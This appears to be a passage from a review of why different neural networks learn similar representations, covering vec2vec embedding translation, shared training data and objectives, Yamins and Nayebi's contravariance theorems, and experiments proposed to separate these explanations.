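Optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible, reached a cosine similarity of 0.70 without finding the right passages. The evidence therefore comes from the ranking rather than from the high cosine alone.

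The vec2vec evidence doesn't depend on CKA or on counting neighbours, and it is hard to explain if the two models have little structure in common. But it is narrower than the Platonic claim, because both models embed text, and translating between them doesn't test whether either matches a vision model. Vec2vec was also trained and tested on passages from the same dataset, Natural Questions. And a trained translator can bend and stretch the vectors, so it can succeed even if the distances between them differ from one model to the other.

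### Shared data, shared objectives or hard tasks

Shared training data is the most ordinary explanation for convergence. Captions and photographs on the web record many of the same facts, such as boats being near water, so models could agree by learning these regularities separately. The choice of test inputs also affects how much models agree. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity probably don't fully explain the agreement, because a representation depends on the inputs as well as the network.

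Training objectives have some effect. CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, had representations more similar to those of language models than the other vision models did, and the similarity fell after further training to classify ImageNet photographs. But shared objectives can't explain all of the similarity between vision and language models, since DINOv2 and the language models had quite different ones.

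In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) develop the idea that hard tasks have few solutions. They measure a task's difficulty at a layer by m, the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity a network of a given design must use to do the task well. If linear maps relate two such networks at that layer and at the next, at least m of the layer's units in one network have exact counterparts in the other, apart from scale.

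A ReLU bends the network's function where its unit crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove the bend or move it to other inputs. If the two networks' units pointed in different directions, their next layers would bend at different inputs, and no linear map could relate those layers.

A second theorem assumes a linear match only at the final layer. If neither network has redundant units, the match extends back through the earlier layers, one at a time. Exceptions exist, but randomly chosen weights would produce one with probability zero. In transformers, the theory predicts matching units inside the feed-forward sublayers, but only a linear match between whole layers in the residual stream.

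Real networks may not meet the conditions for these strong conclusions. In the approximate version of the theorem, errors can grow from layer to layer. If each layer can double the error, the squared error in the bound grows 1,024-fold over five layers, and Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the true factors for real designs. Correct answers also don't guarantee a linear match at the final layer. Two modular-addition networks that each use one circle, with different spacings, can always be right even though no linear map relates their scores. Language modelling fits the theory better because training rewards particular probabilities, not just a correct top answer. Yet only 1 to 5 per cent of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons had consistent counterparts in retrained models, so those models were probably either too redundant or too different in their outputs for the theorem to apply.

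Yamins and Nayebi explain that the theory concerns two solutions to the same task, while the Platonic hypothesis of Huh and colleagues concerns solutions to different tasks in the same world. The theory could help explain why two image classifiers form similar representations, but not yet why a vision model and a language model do.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether shared data explains the agreement between language and vision models by training language models of equal size and similar skill on text with and without descriptions of visible scenes. If the agreement disappeared without the descriptions, shared regularities in the data would be the likely cause. A simpler check would compare the vision models with each caption's word counts. If the word counts matched the vision models almost as well as a large language model did, much of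 the agreement would come from the captions themselves.

Testing how objectives affect convergence requires training the same network on the same data with different goals. Testing contravariance theory requires making the task harder while keeping the data, objective and network size fixed. The theory predicts that more units will match as the task gets harder, especially after researchers remove redundant ones. Yamins and Nayebi cite an encouraging result from Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that harder tasks made recurrent networks' dynamics more similar across random starts, even as their weights became more different.

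None of these experiments would show that models are converging on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes the claim that models learn the same statistics from the stronger claim that they recover the structure of the world, and warns that some of the agreement may reflect spurious correlations. One could test this by adding the same false association to the images and the text, for example by making boats appear mostly in deserts. If larger models agreed more because they had all learned this association, they would be converging on the patterns in their data, even false ones.
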